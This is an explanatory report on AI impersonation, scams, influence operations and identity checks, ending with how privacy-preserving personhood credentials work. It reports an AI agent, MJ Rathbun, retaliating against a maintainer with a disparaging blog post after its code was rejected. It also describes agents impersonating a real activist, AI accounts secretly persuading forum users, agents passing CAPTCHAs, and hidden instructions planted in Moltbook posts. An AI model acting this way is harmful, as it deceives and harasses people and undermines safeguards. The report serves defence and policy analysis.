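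Users of the forum publicly mark the comments that change their minds. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reported that the AI comments earned this mark three to six times as often as human ones, and that no user had said they suspected AI wrote them. The lack of accusations is good evidence that the accounts blended in, but it is weaker than a test in which users had to judge whether AI wrote a comment, because some readers may have had doubts and not mentioned them. The persuasion figure compares the accounts with the forum's ordinary commenters, many of whom put little effort into a reply.

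The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it had ended, objected that nobody had consented and that the accounts had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. People had discussed painful subjects with AI accounts posing as people who had lived through them. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a copy of the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its users. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

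Most exchanges on the forum were brief, but a romance-scam trial by Gressel and colleagues lasted a week. Volunteers wrote to both an AI and a human operator, and believed both were people. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the AI, against 18% for the human operators. The trial was small, and the human operators were not career criminals with months of practice. Still, it suggests that someone who isn't looking for an AI can write to one for a week without noticing.

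### Software as the judge

Zafar and colleagues argue that detecting fakes is a losing contest, because every improvement in the generators removes the traces that detectors look for. So far, though, the best software spots AI much better than people do. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment and asked which of each pair involved only humans. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of them. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%.

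Like people, the two language models were worse at detecting an AI that had a character to play. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%. GPTZero's accuracy held steady, but it identified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time, while both language models did so every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects familiar kinds of language model and may miss an AI built differently. All the chatbots in the test were also older than the best judges, which may have seen similar text in training, an advantage a detector lacks against a newly released model.

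Detectors of fake speech have a similar problem. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall but only about 84% on two types of speech generator, one of which was also among the hardest for human listeners. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (2026) notes that detectors that do well on familiar data often do much worse when the generator, recording channel or audio compression changes. In a small forensic test, *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, a commercial detector gave cloned sentences an average probability of 0.86 of being fake, but gave one of them only 0.12.

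Even GPTZero's 89% accuracy overstates how well it would work for the Mill Street moderators. That figure is how often it could tell which of two conversations involved an AI, but moderators have to judge each account by itself. On single conversations, GPTZero was right 77% of the time. If that accuracy is the same for people and AI, and the developer runs 60 of the forum's 400 accounts, GPTZero would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 78 real residents as AI.

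## What impersonation by AI has been documented?

In 2024 an employee of Arup, a London-based engineering company, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses) of his chief financial officer and several colleagues. He wired about $25.5 million to criminals before learning that the people on the call were fake. DiResta briefly recounts the case in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*.

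The laboratory studies of faces and voices did not test live video calls, but Arup's loss proves that a fake one can succeed. Nobody knows how often such calls fail, because a company that spots a fake finance chief has little reason to publicise it. Several fake colleagues may be more convincing than one, because an employee who doubts one face can be reassured when everyone else on the call behaves normally.

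In 2025 impostors posed as senior US officials. DiResta mentions several cases in which they used AI to clone the voices of senior figures in the Trump administration and tried to get lawmakers to communicate with them, but she names no lawmaker who was deceived. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists two public warnings about messages from false officials, one issued in May 2025 and the other in December, when the campaign was still running. As at Arup, people seem to have run the deception and used AI to imitate someone else.

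Criminals also clone the voices of ordinary people, usually to tell a relative that someone is in trouble. Such calls were very persuasive in a small experiment, but victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, according to the FBI. The true figure is probably higher, since some victims don't report their losses. Even so, these losses are small compared with the billions that Americans lose to fake investments.

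### Employees with invented pasts

North Korean operatives who take remote jobs at Western technology companies have to keep up their deception every working day, whereas the Arup thieves had to do so for only one call. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the operatives used its model Claude to invent careers and portfolios, adapt their CVs to each vacancy, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do the job, and about 80% of their use of Claude looked like the work of someone already employed. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korea's weapons programmes.

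North Korea used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. The operatives Anthropic observed apparently could not write basic code or a professional email on their own. In one request, as reconstructed by Anthropic, an operative asked what a smiley face meant. Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the limit imposed by training and that one operative can probably now hold several jobs at once.

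The second conclusion is an inference, because Anthropic could see what the operatives typed but not how many salaries they drew. Its sample may also make the scheme as a whole look more dependent on AI than it is, since skilled programmers would have had less reason to ask Claude for basic help.

Some applicants disguise themselves during the interview too. The FBI describes video interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough is audible but not visible. Victims reported losing less than $13 million to employment scams involving AI in 2025. The FBI thinks the sum is low because the impostors usually want access to the company's computer network. In January 2025, it warned that North Korean workers were using stolen data to extort money.

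A check for bots would not have stopped these workers, because a real person held each job. The employer needed to know who that person was and whether they matched the CV.

### A cloned activist

The closest documented case to the false Rosa Lind is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, the operators cloned the Telegram account of a real Iranian activist. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote, told the agent that it was now the activist, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. Their impersonation accounts also sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

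As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. This matters because most experiments on impersonation have used strangers, whereas these contacts had dealt with the real man. But Anthropic saw the operation from the operators' side, and a contact who grew suspicious might simply have stopped replying.

Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for its political wing's media outlets. The agent kept a long-term memory, so it could keep producing material without a person directing every session. People still supplied the doctrine, and a committee approved content. The operators also collected posts from over 500 channels to sort people inside Iran by city, occupation, politics and arrest history. They analysed about 52,000 messages to build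 psychological profiles of dozens of these people.

The agent exploited existing trust, as Zafar and colleagues predicted. It differed from their Infinite Impostor because it took the activist's place instead of secretly relaying messages between him and his friends.

### Romance, then a bill

Scammers have used AI to engage many people at once, but have kept humans for the most profitable part. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis to young Indonesian men. Men who followed the advertisement reached a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked what kind of woman they were looking for and sent them to Telegram, where they received both automated messages and messages from human workers. Then a "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages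 that pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. In daily reports, the scammers recorded a "kill" value for each victim, the amount they hoped to take at the end.

OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on the scammers' own messages and could not check their claims. The division of labour is easier to believe because romance-scam insiders described the same one to Gressel and colleagues, with software taking over the first contact and experienced staff handling the money.

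A second network targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. Its members posed as at least six invented law firms, as real attorneys and as the FBI's complaint centre, and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT most often to translate, but also to write advertisements and forge credentials. Americans made 10,516 complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, though that sum may include money lost in the original scams.

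OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a Cambodian scam network that used AI to make its existing routines more efficient rather than to build new ones. *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (Bîzgă, August 2026) reported on another Southeast Asian operation, whose members used ChatGPT to invent personas and translate conversations. OpenAI also found signs of forced labour in that operation, which suggests that AI had not yet made forced labour unprofitable.

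### Crowds without an audience

The sixty false residents of Mill Street would be a small operation by current standards. Anthropic shut down an operation that had about a thousand fake accounts on X. It was run from an account that Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company. The operators used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Their control panel let them choose how many artificial views a post or politician would get, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

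A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 invented news sites with invented reporters. The agency promoted the sites through 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 others that posted comments. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

Neither operation seems to have found many real readers. Anthropic grades reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. It put both operations in category two because it saw no sign that their material had spread beyond their own accounts. On 11 September 2025, the French network's supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, the kind of pattern Zafar and colleagues expect a large group of fakes to leave.

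Anthropic often stops operations before they can build an audience, which partly explains the low engagement. But OpenAI also found that some published AI-generated posts received almost no views, while others from the same batch received tens of thousands. The difference seems to have been due to the popularity of the account that posted them. This supports one explanation for the weak results of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which is that it had enough posts but too little attention.

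The widest genuine reach that Anthropic found came from state media. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station that already had listeners. Claude did work that would otherwise have required an editorial staff. Anthropic placed the operation in category four.

Operators can also exploit an institution's reputation. Anthropic attributes one such campaign with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and put a Sudanese human rights group's name on testimony written for the UN Human Rights Council. Diplomats who heard that testimony would have thought it came from independent local witnesses.

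In the largest and most labour-intensive operation OpenAI described, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and tactics that included posing as US officials to intimidate critics. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but later reports suggested that the staff had gone ahead without it.

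OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used accounts to pose as Americans and Chinese immigrants, and who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

### An agent with no evident owner

In 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used open-source charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the code. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. It also found his personal website, commented on his other work and called him weak, defensive and insecure.

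Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software for operating personal AI agents. The instruction file that defined its character described it as a "scientific programming God". According to DiResta, the person behind it was hard to identify and never had to take responsibility.

Rathbun's own post referred to "an AI agent", so readers did not need a detector to know it was software. It also did not copy a real person. Shambaugh's problem was that he did not know for whom the agent was acting, which was the fourth of the Mill Street moderators' questions. DiResta, who co-wrote the personhood credentials proposal, calls this problem "attribution collapse". Outsiders cannot tell whether an agent is posing as a person, carrying out a person's wishes or substituting its own judgment for theirs.

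Because Rathbun's owner remains hidden, outsiders also can't rule out that a person ordered the post. DiResta treats the attack as the agent's own action, an unexpected result of grandiose instructions, which is plausible.

### What do the fraud figures measure?

Reported losses to fraud rose sharply in 2025. The FBI counts all internet crime, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, counts consumer fraud and lists impostor scams separately. The FTC (2026) reports that losses to impostors have nearly tripled since 2020.

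| Reported losses in the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet crime, all kinds | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Internet crime, complaints that mention AI | not recorded | $893 million |
| Consumer fraud, all kinds | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Impostor scams, all kinds | $2.95 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Business impostors | $866 million | nearly $1 billion |
| Government impostors | $789 million | $920 million |

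The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together, because a victim may report the same loss to both. The FTC received more than a million reports about impostors in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five involved no financial loss. The median loss among the rest was $700.

The increase may not be due to AI, since criminals ran all of these scams before they had it, and many of the scams in the totals still don't need it. If AI were mainly making impostors more successful, we might expect their share of consumer fraud losses to grow, but it fell from about 24% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the FTC counts investment scams separately, at $7.9 billion, and many of those also rely on invented people.

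The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mention AI, accounting for about 4% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI somewhere. The count misses people who never found out that AI had written the messages or cloned the voice, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. It could also include someone who lost money in a fake fund that promised to trade with AI, even if a person wrote the whole pitch. The figure should also be treated as rough because the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the complaints.

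Only 260 of the 32,424 complaints about people posing as government officials mentioned AI. AI may be rare in this kind of fraud, or it may be hard to notice.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure the harm AI caused, because some victims would have believed a human scammer on the phone. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare similar scams with and without AI, and they can't do that from complaints alone.

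### How much did the AI do by itself?

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues defined four levels of autonomy for influence operations, ranging from AI as a writing tool to agents that revise a campaign's goals. The levels also loosely fit fraud.

| Case | Approximate level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arup and the false US officials | 1 | AI supplied a likeness |
| North Korean workers | 1 | A person held each job and asked AI for help |
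| False law firms | 1 | Scammers used AI to write and translate |
| Malaysian network | 2 | People directed about a thousand invented accounts |
| Klub Romantis | 1 to 3 | A chatbot handled the first contact, and people handled the payments |
| Cloned activist | 2 to 3 | An agent with a memory held conversations within a plan that people had set |
| MJ Rathbun | 3 or 4, if nobody ordered the attack | The agent turned from submitting code to discrediting a critic |

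A higher level of independence does not mean more harm. Arup lost $25.5 million to AI at the lowest level, while Rathbun, possibly the most independent of these AIs, took no money.

Agents already do more of the work in hacking than in impersonation. Anthropic found teams of agents searching for weaknesses, breaking in and stealing data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days, with little human input. People were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing the results and making money from them. One reason for the difference may be that an agent trying to break into a computer usually gets quick feedback on whether an attempt has worked, while an agent posing as a person may have to wait weeks for signs that someone trusts it.

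Nobody has documented convincing, tailored deception at anything near planetary scale. The activist's impostors sent their false headline to a few dozen people. Klub Romantis may have dealt with hundreds of men at a time. The Malaysian network was larger, but its accounts mostly reposted material and inflated view counts, which takes far less skill than imitating a friend. These cases still show a trade-off between fidelity and scale, though it is weaker than it was.

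However, investigators are more likely to hear about a clumsy impostor than a perfect one. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor only their own models, and they publish only some of what they find. None of the impersonation cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so those cases may understate what current AI could do. Staff of the Chinese operation also ran AI models on their own machines, where no AI company could monitor them.

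## How do today's identity checks fail?

Whoever ran the Malaysian network needed about a thousand accounts on X, and X, like most platforms, checks people when they sign up. Platforms usually ask for something that an honest user already has and a cheat would need many times over, such as a phone number or a passport. This check fails when a cheat can easily get many of them or borrow other people's.

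### Phone numbers

Suppose the Mill Street forum sends a code by text message to every new member. The moderators are assuming that phone numbers are expensive or troublesome enough to stop the developer from getting sixty of them. Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* by recording the daily prices that an open market charges for getting through such checks, covering 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

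| Country | One phone check | Sixty accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $296 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $194 |
| United States | $0.26 | $16 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $6 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $5 |

Prices also differ between platforms. The worldwide average for X was $0.10 per account, so the phone checks for the Malaysian network's thousand accounts would have cost about $100. In The Jerusalem Post, Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial".

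When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap arose because platforms now recognise and block many of the virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk. But even if a buyer had to pay for every failure, a 21% success rate would raise the average American price to only about $1.24.

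The researchers also found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but they found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram. They think this is because people on the two messaging apps can see which country a number comes from, so anyone running an influence campaign there needs local numbers. The price data doesn't identify the buyers, and ordinary scammers may also be busier at election time.

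In October 2025, police working with the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust shut down a single service in Latvia that rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries. The State Police of Latvia, in *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel”* (2025), estimated that customers had used the numbers to open about 50 million accounts on more than 160 online services. Europol counted over 49 million, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*.

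Police seized 40,000 active SIM cards and hundreds of thousands of others. Those quantities are plausible because 50 million accounts would require roughly 300,000 numbers if each number could open one account on each of 160 services. A single number could represent a different invented person on every service, even though the forum's moderators might assume it represents one person.

Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes how some customers used the accounts. They posed on WhatsApp as a son or daughter with an emergency and a new number, pretended to be police officers, and advertised fake shops and investments. At least 3,200 people in Austria and Latvia lost nearly €5 million. That is about one known victim for every 15,000 accounts. The count excludes victims in other countries, and many accounts may have been used for things that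 nobody reports to the police, such as fake reviews.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA works only if software can't do a task that people find easy. Futurism reported that in July 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ticking an "I am not a robot" box while it worked on a task. *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, classes the event as a hazard because no harm had followed.

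One ticked box is weak evidence. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, in which eight AI models attempted ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90% of the CAPTCHAs. Four of the models read distorted text, one of the oldest types, without a mistake. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was harder, with a best score of 56%.

Some CAPTCHAs also judge how the visitor moves and clicks. When the researchers added these checks to eight of the puzzle types, Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 45%. In June 2026, therefore, checking behaviour still looked like a fairly good defence. By October, newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were passing roughly 60% to 80% of behaviour-checking CAPTCHAs in the more successful set-ups, according to *Correct Answers,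 Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

These were simulations, and large websites can use other evidence about a visitor that the researchers did not reproduce. But even a CAPTCHA that software passes only 45% of the time is little obstacle on a site that allows unlimited attempts. CAPTCHAs remain useful against crude software. The three weakest models in the June test solved between 9% and 20% of the ordinary puzzles, and almost none when their behaviour also counted.

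A CAPTCHA can also block software that the website's owner would welcome. If Rosa sends an agent to order flour, the miller's website may block it along with the developer's bots. To treat them differently, the miller would have to know who each agent is acting for, and solving a puzzle doesn't show that.

### Documents and selfies

Banks and other services that need a customer's legal name often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie or short video. They assume that the document is genuine and that its owner is in front of the camera. People can no longer reliably tell AI-generated faces from photographs, so companies use software to look for forgeries. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, published in November 2026, covers a year of such checks, ending in August 2026. Entrust sells these checks, so it benefits commercially if the threat appears serious and its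 products appear to work.

Entrust classed 2.5% of documents as fraudulent, down from 3.1% a year earlier and the lowest rate in the eight years it has published these figures. But the forgeries it caught were better made. Crude ones, with mistakes such as the wrong font, fell from 98% of the total to 60%, while those that took more skill or closer inspection to detect rose from about 2% to 39%.

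Together, these figures imply that the better forgeries rose from about 0.06% of all documents to 1%. A rise that steep in one year may be partly due to how Entrust grades forgeries. A deeper problem is that Entrust can count only the fraud it detects, so a falling fraud rate could mean either that fewer people are cheating or that more of them are getting through undetected.

Fake physical cards, which criminals were printing long before they had AI, made up 61% of the document fraud, so AI was not behind most of it. Deepfakes matter more for the selfie check. Entrust detected about one every three minutes, 165% more than in the previous year, and 94% were aimed at financial services. A year earlier, Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) linked deepfakes to one in five attempts to cheat a biometric check.

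Entrust also counts injection attacks, in which the images sent to the check don't come from a live camera. It reports that the number of these attacks rose by 224% and, elsewhere in the same publication, that their rate rose by 40%. If both figures are right, much of the growth came from Entrust checking more people, and the same may be true of the increase in deepfakes.

A significant share of the injected material consists of real photographs and videos of customers, stolen and used to impersonate them. Software that looks for traces of AI does not flag this material because AI did not generate it. The bank has confirmed that the face matches the document, but not that the customer is present.

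Checks on personal details have fared worse. American companies long identified people by their address, date of birth and Social Security number, assuming few others would know all three. Entrust says that after repeated data breaches, criminals often have these details too. Kimery (2026) reports in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* that NIST, Congress and the US Treasury are now promoting cryptographic forms of identity, as breaches and AI fraud expose the limits of checking documents.

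### Badges and reputations

A "verified" badge means that a platform once checked the account. Zafar and colleagues argue that when AI agents can pass the check and invent a believable history, the badge is "at best, noise" and at worst helps the attacker, because other users lower their guard. This argument depends on agents passing the check often, and no published figures establish how often they do.

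A badge can mislead people even if the original check was perfect, because the account may have changed hands. Suppose the library verified Rosa two years ago and the forum put a badge beside her name. A thief who takes over her account today gets the badge and ten years of friendly posts about bread, without having to fool the librarian or earn anybody's trust.

In some industries, fraud on existing accounts is now more common than fraud at sign-up. Among Entrust's banking customers, takeovers of existing accounts made up 52% of fraud and new fraudulent accounts 48%. In payments, 56% of fraud came after the customer had signed up. Entrust argues that a stolen account is often worth more than a new one because the real owner has already built up a normal pattern of activity, and that account recovery is often a business's weakest identity check.

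Sometimes a criminal persuades an account's real owner to approve a payment or complete an identity check. An identity check can't stop this, because the real owner is taking it. Entrust's reports of such manipulation rose by 520% in a year, but were still only 4% of all its fraud reports.

Entrust recommends checking people again whenever the risk rises, for instance when they recover an account or change their contact details. Entrust sells identity checks and would naturally favour more of them, but some of its potential customers seem to agree. *Synthetic IDs, ghost broking push insurers beyond one-time identity checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that insurers are moving towards continuous monitoring, from the start of a policy through to any claims.

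### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had almost none of these checks. Agents could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes agents writing about parody lobster religions and wondering what it was like to have a sister. By the end of the month, the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was struck that they were "self-organizing". Moltbook's founder said that AI had written all of the site's code.

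The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and alter Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so one person could have created millions.

Moltbook also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI. People could post under an agent's name, which is the reverse of the usual worry that software will pass for a person. Visitors who thought they were watching AIs talk to each other may have been reading something a person had written.

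Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (also quoted in Fortune, 2026). The ownership records are good evidence of fleets but weaker evidence of who was in control, because someone with 88 agents could have left them all to post by themselves. A few owners may also have had most of the agents, which the average would not show.

Even 17,000 may overstate the number of people, because Moltbook identified owners by details such as an email address and an X account, and one person can have several of both. Limiting each owner to one agent would have cut the total from 1.5 million to 17,000, but anyone who wanted more agents could have signed up as another owner.

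In a separate failure, the open database exposed the login credentials of every agent, so an outsider could have taken over any account, including the most popular. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of a well-known agent suddenly promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. The database also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained credentials for other companies' services.

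Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook made its first repair less than two hours later. This protected the credentials but still let outsiders change posts, which Wiz proved by editing one. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next day. Wiz did not report that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it questioned whether the posts, votes and scores from that period were reliable. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently.

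Tran thinks consensus could be fabricated on Moltbook, because one operator could reinforce a swarm with hijacked agents that already had good reputations. Tran cites an assessment of the site's first 72 hours that found 506 attempts to hide instructions for other agents in posts, most of them by a single actor.

### Which checks still raise an attacker's costs?

A check that can be beaten is still useful if it makes each attack more expensive. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing model, an attacker using AI could profit from anyone who stood to lose about $11 or more. If the attacker also had to buy a new account for each target, the average American phone check would raise that threshold to about $32, and the average Japanese one to about $400.

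The effect almost disappears if one account stays open long enough to contact a thousand people, because the attacker pays for that account only once. Phone checks are therefore most useful on platforms that close bad accounts quickly.

National rules can make the checks more expensive. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo identification rules. But an operator targeting Japanese Facebook users can register the accounts in Russia, and most readers would not know. Strict rules in one country help mainly on services where people can see where a number comes from. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers withdrew their Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling numbers from other countries.

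Document and selfie checks are harder to get through in bulk, and the best evidence that they deter fraud comes from banks. Entrust found that the fraud rate at traditional banks was 81% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and it credits sustained investment in identity checks and fraud prevention. Some of the criminals may have moved to digital-first banks, where deepfake attacks rose by 714% in a single year. A bank that drives criminals to its competitors protects its own customers, but the public benefits only to the extent that total fraud falls.

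Stronger logins still work well for protecting an existing account. Experts consulted for a report for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said that account verification and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, can dramatically reduce unauthorised access, though they add some inconvenience. On Mill Street, a second proof would help keep a thief out of Rosa's account, but it would not stop the developer from voting sixty times.

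## How can someone prove they are a person without saying who they are?

The Mill Street moderators want each resident to vote once, so they need to count people but not necessarily name them. Adler and colleagues designed the personhood credential for this kind of problem. An issuer that gives someone a credential certifies that it believes they are a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. Without the limit of one credential per person, the developer could collect sixty credentials as easily as sixty phone numbers.

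### Wristbands and parties

The privacy half of the design goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum. In *Security without Identification*, Chaum (1985) warned that organisations were using computers to exchange personal information that people had no way of checking. Chaum's *New Paradigm for Individuals in Information Age* describes a system in which a person uses a different pseudonym with each organisation and can have at most one at each. Even if all the organisations conspired, they could not tell from the pseudonyms which belonged to the same person.

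Chaum's idea became known as the anonymous credential. In *Anonymous credentials: an illustrated primer*, Green (2026) compares it to a wristband at a club. The doorman checks a guest's driving licence and gives them a plain wristband, and the barman serves anyone wearing one without learning their name.

Unlike a wristband, a digital file is easy to copy. If an issuer gave everybody the same file, a thief who stole one could give copies to any number of bots, and websites couldn't detect them because every holder would present an identical file. Chaum solved this by making each credential work only once. The user picks a long random serial number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it, using a method called a blind signature. Websites then reject any serial number already used.

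Single-use credentials are already common. Green's second primer on anonymous credentials (2026) estimates that billions of people use a system called Privacy Pass every day, mostly without knowing it, to get past CAPTCHAs and similar checks. But *Clear Human Web* (2026) points out that Privacy Pass has no issuer that checks whether users are people, so its tokens don't show that a person is present.

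The other half of the design, the limit of one per person, owes much to cryptocurrency communities, which wanted to distribute votes and new coins among strangers. Bitcoin gives more influence to people with more computing power, and some of its rivals give more to people with more money. In *Proof-of-Personhood*, Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed instead counting the people physically present at an event called a pseudonym party.

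If Mill Street held one in the town hall, residents would arrive with a public key on their phones, and the doors would close at a fixed time. Each organiser would record one key per person and stamp that person with ink. The residents would then move to another room and could not come back. Nobody would have to give a name, and people could wear masks. Observers would film the event to catch anyone who tried to get two tokens, or any organiser who refused someone a token.

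The party meets Douceur's condition that everyone must take the test at the same moment, so the developer can't join the queue fifty times. But anyone who is ill or working that evening has to wait until the next party to get a token.

### The two requirements

Adler and colleagues require a personhood credential system to have two properties:

- **Credential limits.** The issuer aims to give each person at most one credential. It runs a uniqueness check at enrolment, and it makes credentials expire or checks the holders again, so that a stolen or sold credential does not work for ever.
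- **Unlinkable pseudonymity.** Each service knows the holder only by a service-specific pseudonym. Neither the issuer nor the services can connect one person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

To refuse Rosa a second credential, the library has to keep some record of her, but it must not be able to connect that record with anything she does online. The usual solution is to keep the list of people who have enrolled separate from the list of valid credentials.

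### From the library to the forum

Rosa brings her driver's licence to the library. The librarian checks it and looks for its number on a list of licences that people have already used to enrol. The number isn't there, so the librarian adds it. This is the uniqueness check, and its reliability depends on the document, since someone with two valid licences could enrol twice.

Adler and colleagues want enrolment to depend on something that happened offline, so that nobody can use software to collect credentials. Rosa might not have to visit the desk, because a passport, for example, is evidence that its holder once completed the in-person steps to get it.

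Next, Rosa's phone generates a long random secret, which serves as her private key, and computes the matching public key. The library adds the public key to a second list, which contains all valid keys and which anyone can read. It does not write down which licence goes with which key. It must also avoid recording the time of each entry, because someone could then match the two lists line by line. (In other designs, the library signs a credential that contains the secret in hidden form, instead of publishing a list.)

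When Rosa joins the forum, her phone uses the secret and the forum's name to compute a code, which will be her pseudonym there. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the secret for some key on the library's list and that it computed the code from that same secret. If the proof covered only the key, Rosa could open as many accounts as she liked by inventing a new code for each one.

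The forum's server checks the proof against the library's list and then looks for the code among those it has stored. If the code is new, Rosa gets an account. The server doesn't need to tell the library that a particular person has joined, so the library doesn't learn where Rosa uses her credential.

Rosa's anonymity depends on how many other people have enrolled. If the list has 5,000 keys, the moderators know only that she is one of 5,000 people. On the library's first morning, when the list has three keys, her identity is much easier to guess.

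### How one secret makes many pseudonyms

The calculation can be written as:

P = H(s, service)

Here s is Rosa's secret, "service" is the name of the website, and P is her pseudonym there. H is a public function that mixes its inputs into a number that looks random. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the secret. With invented four-digit codes (real ones are far longer), the results might be:

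| Who signs up | Where | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Mill Street forum | 4821 |
| Rosa, trying again | Mill Street forum | 4821 |
| Rosa | Local newspaper | 9306 |
| The miller | Mill Street forum | 1577 |

The forum recognises Rosa's second attempt because 4821 is already in its records. If the forum and the newspaper compare databases, they find 4821 in one and 9306 in the other, with nothing to show that the codes belong to the same person. Cryptographers call such a code a nullifier. The idea comes from electronic cash, where it stops people from spending a coin twice.

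This works only if the secret is hard to guess. If Rosa's secret were a four-digit PIN, the forum could try all 10,000 possibilities until one produced 4821, and then compute her code at the newspaper. If the library chose the secret, it could track her across every service, which is why Green stresses that the issuer must not learn it. The phone must also make sure that each service uses its own name, because two services using the same name would get the same code.

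The formula also limits the damage from copying. If a thief makes a thousand copies of Rosa's secret, the formula gives 4821 for every copy, so the thief can open at most one account on the forum. The thief could still take her place on services she hasn't joined yet.

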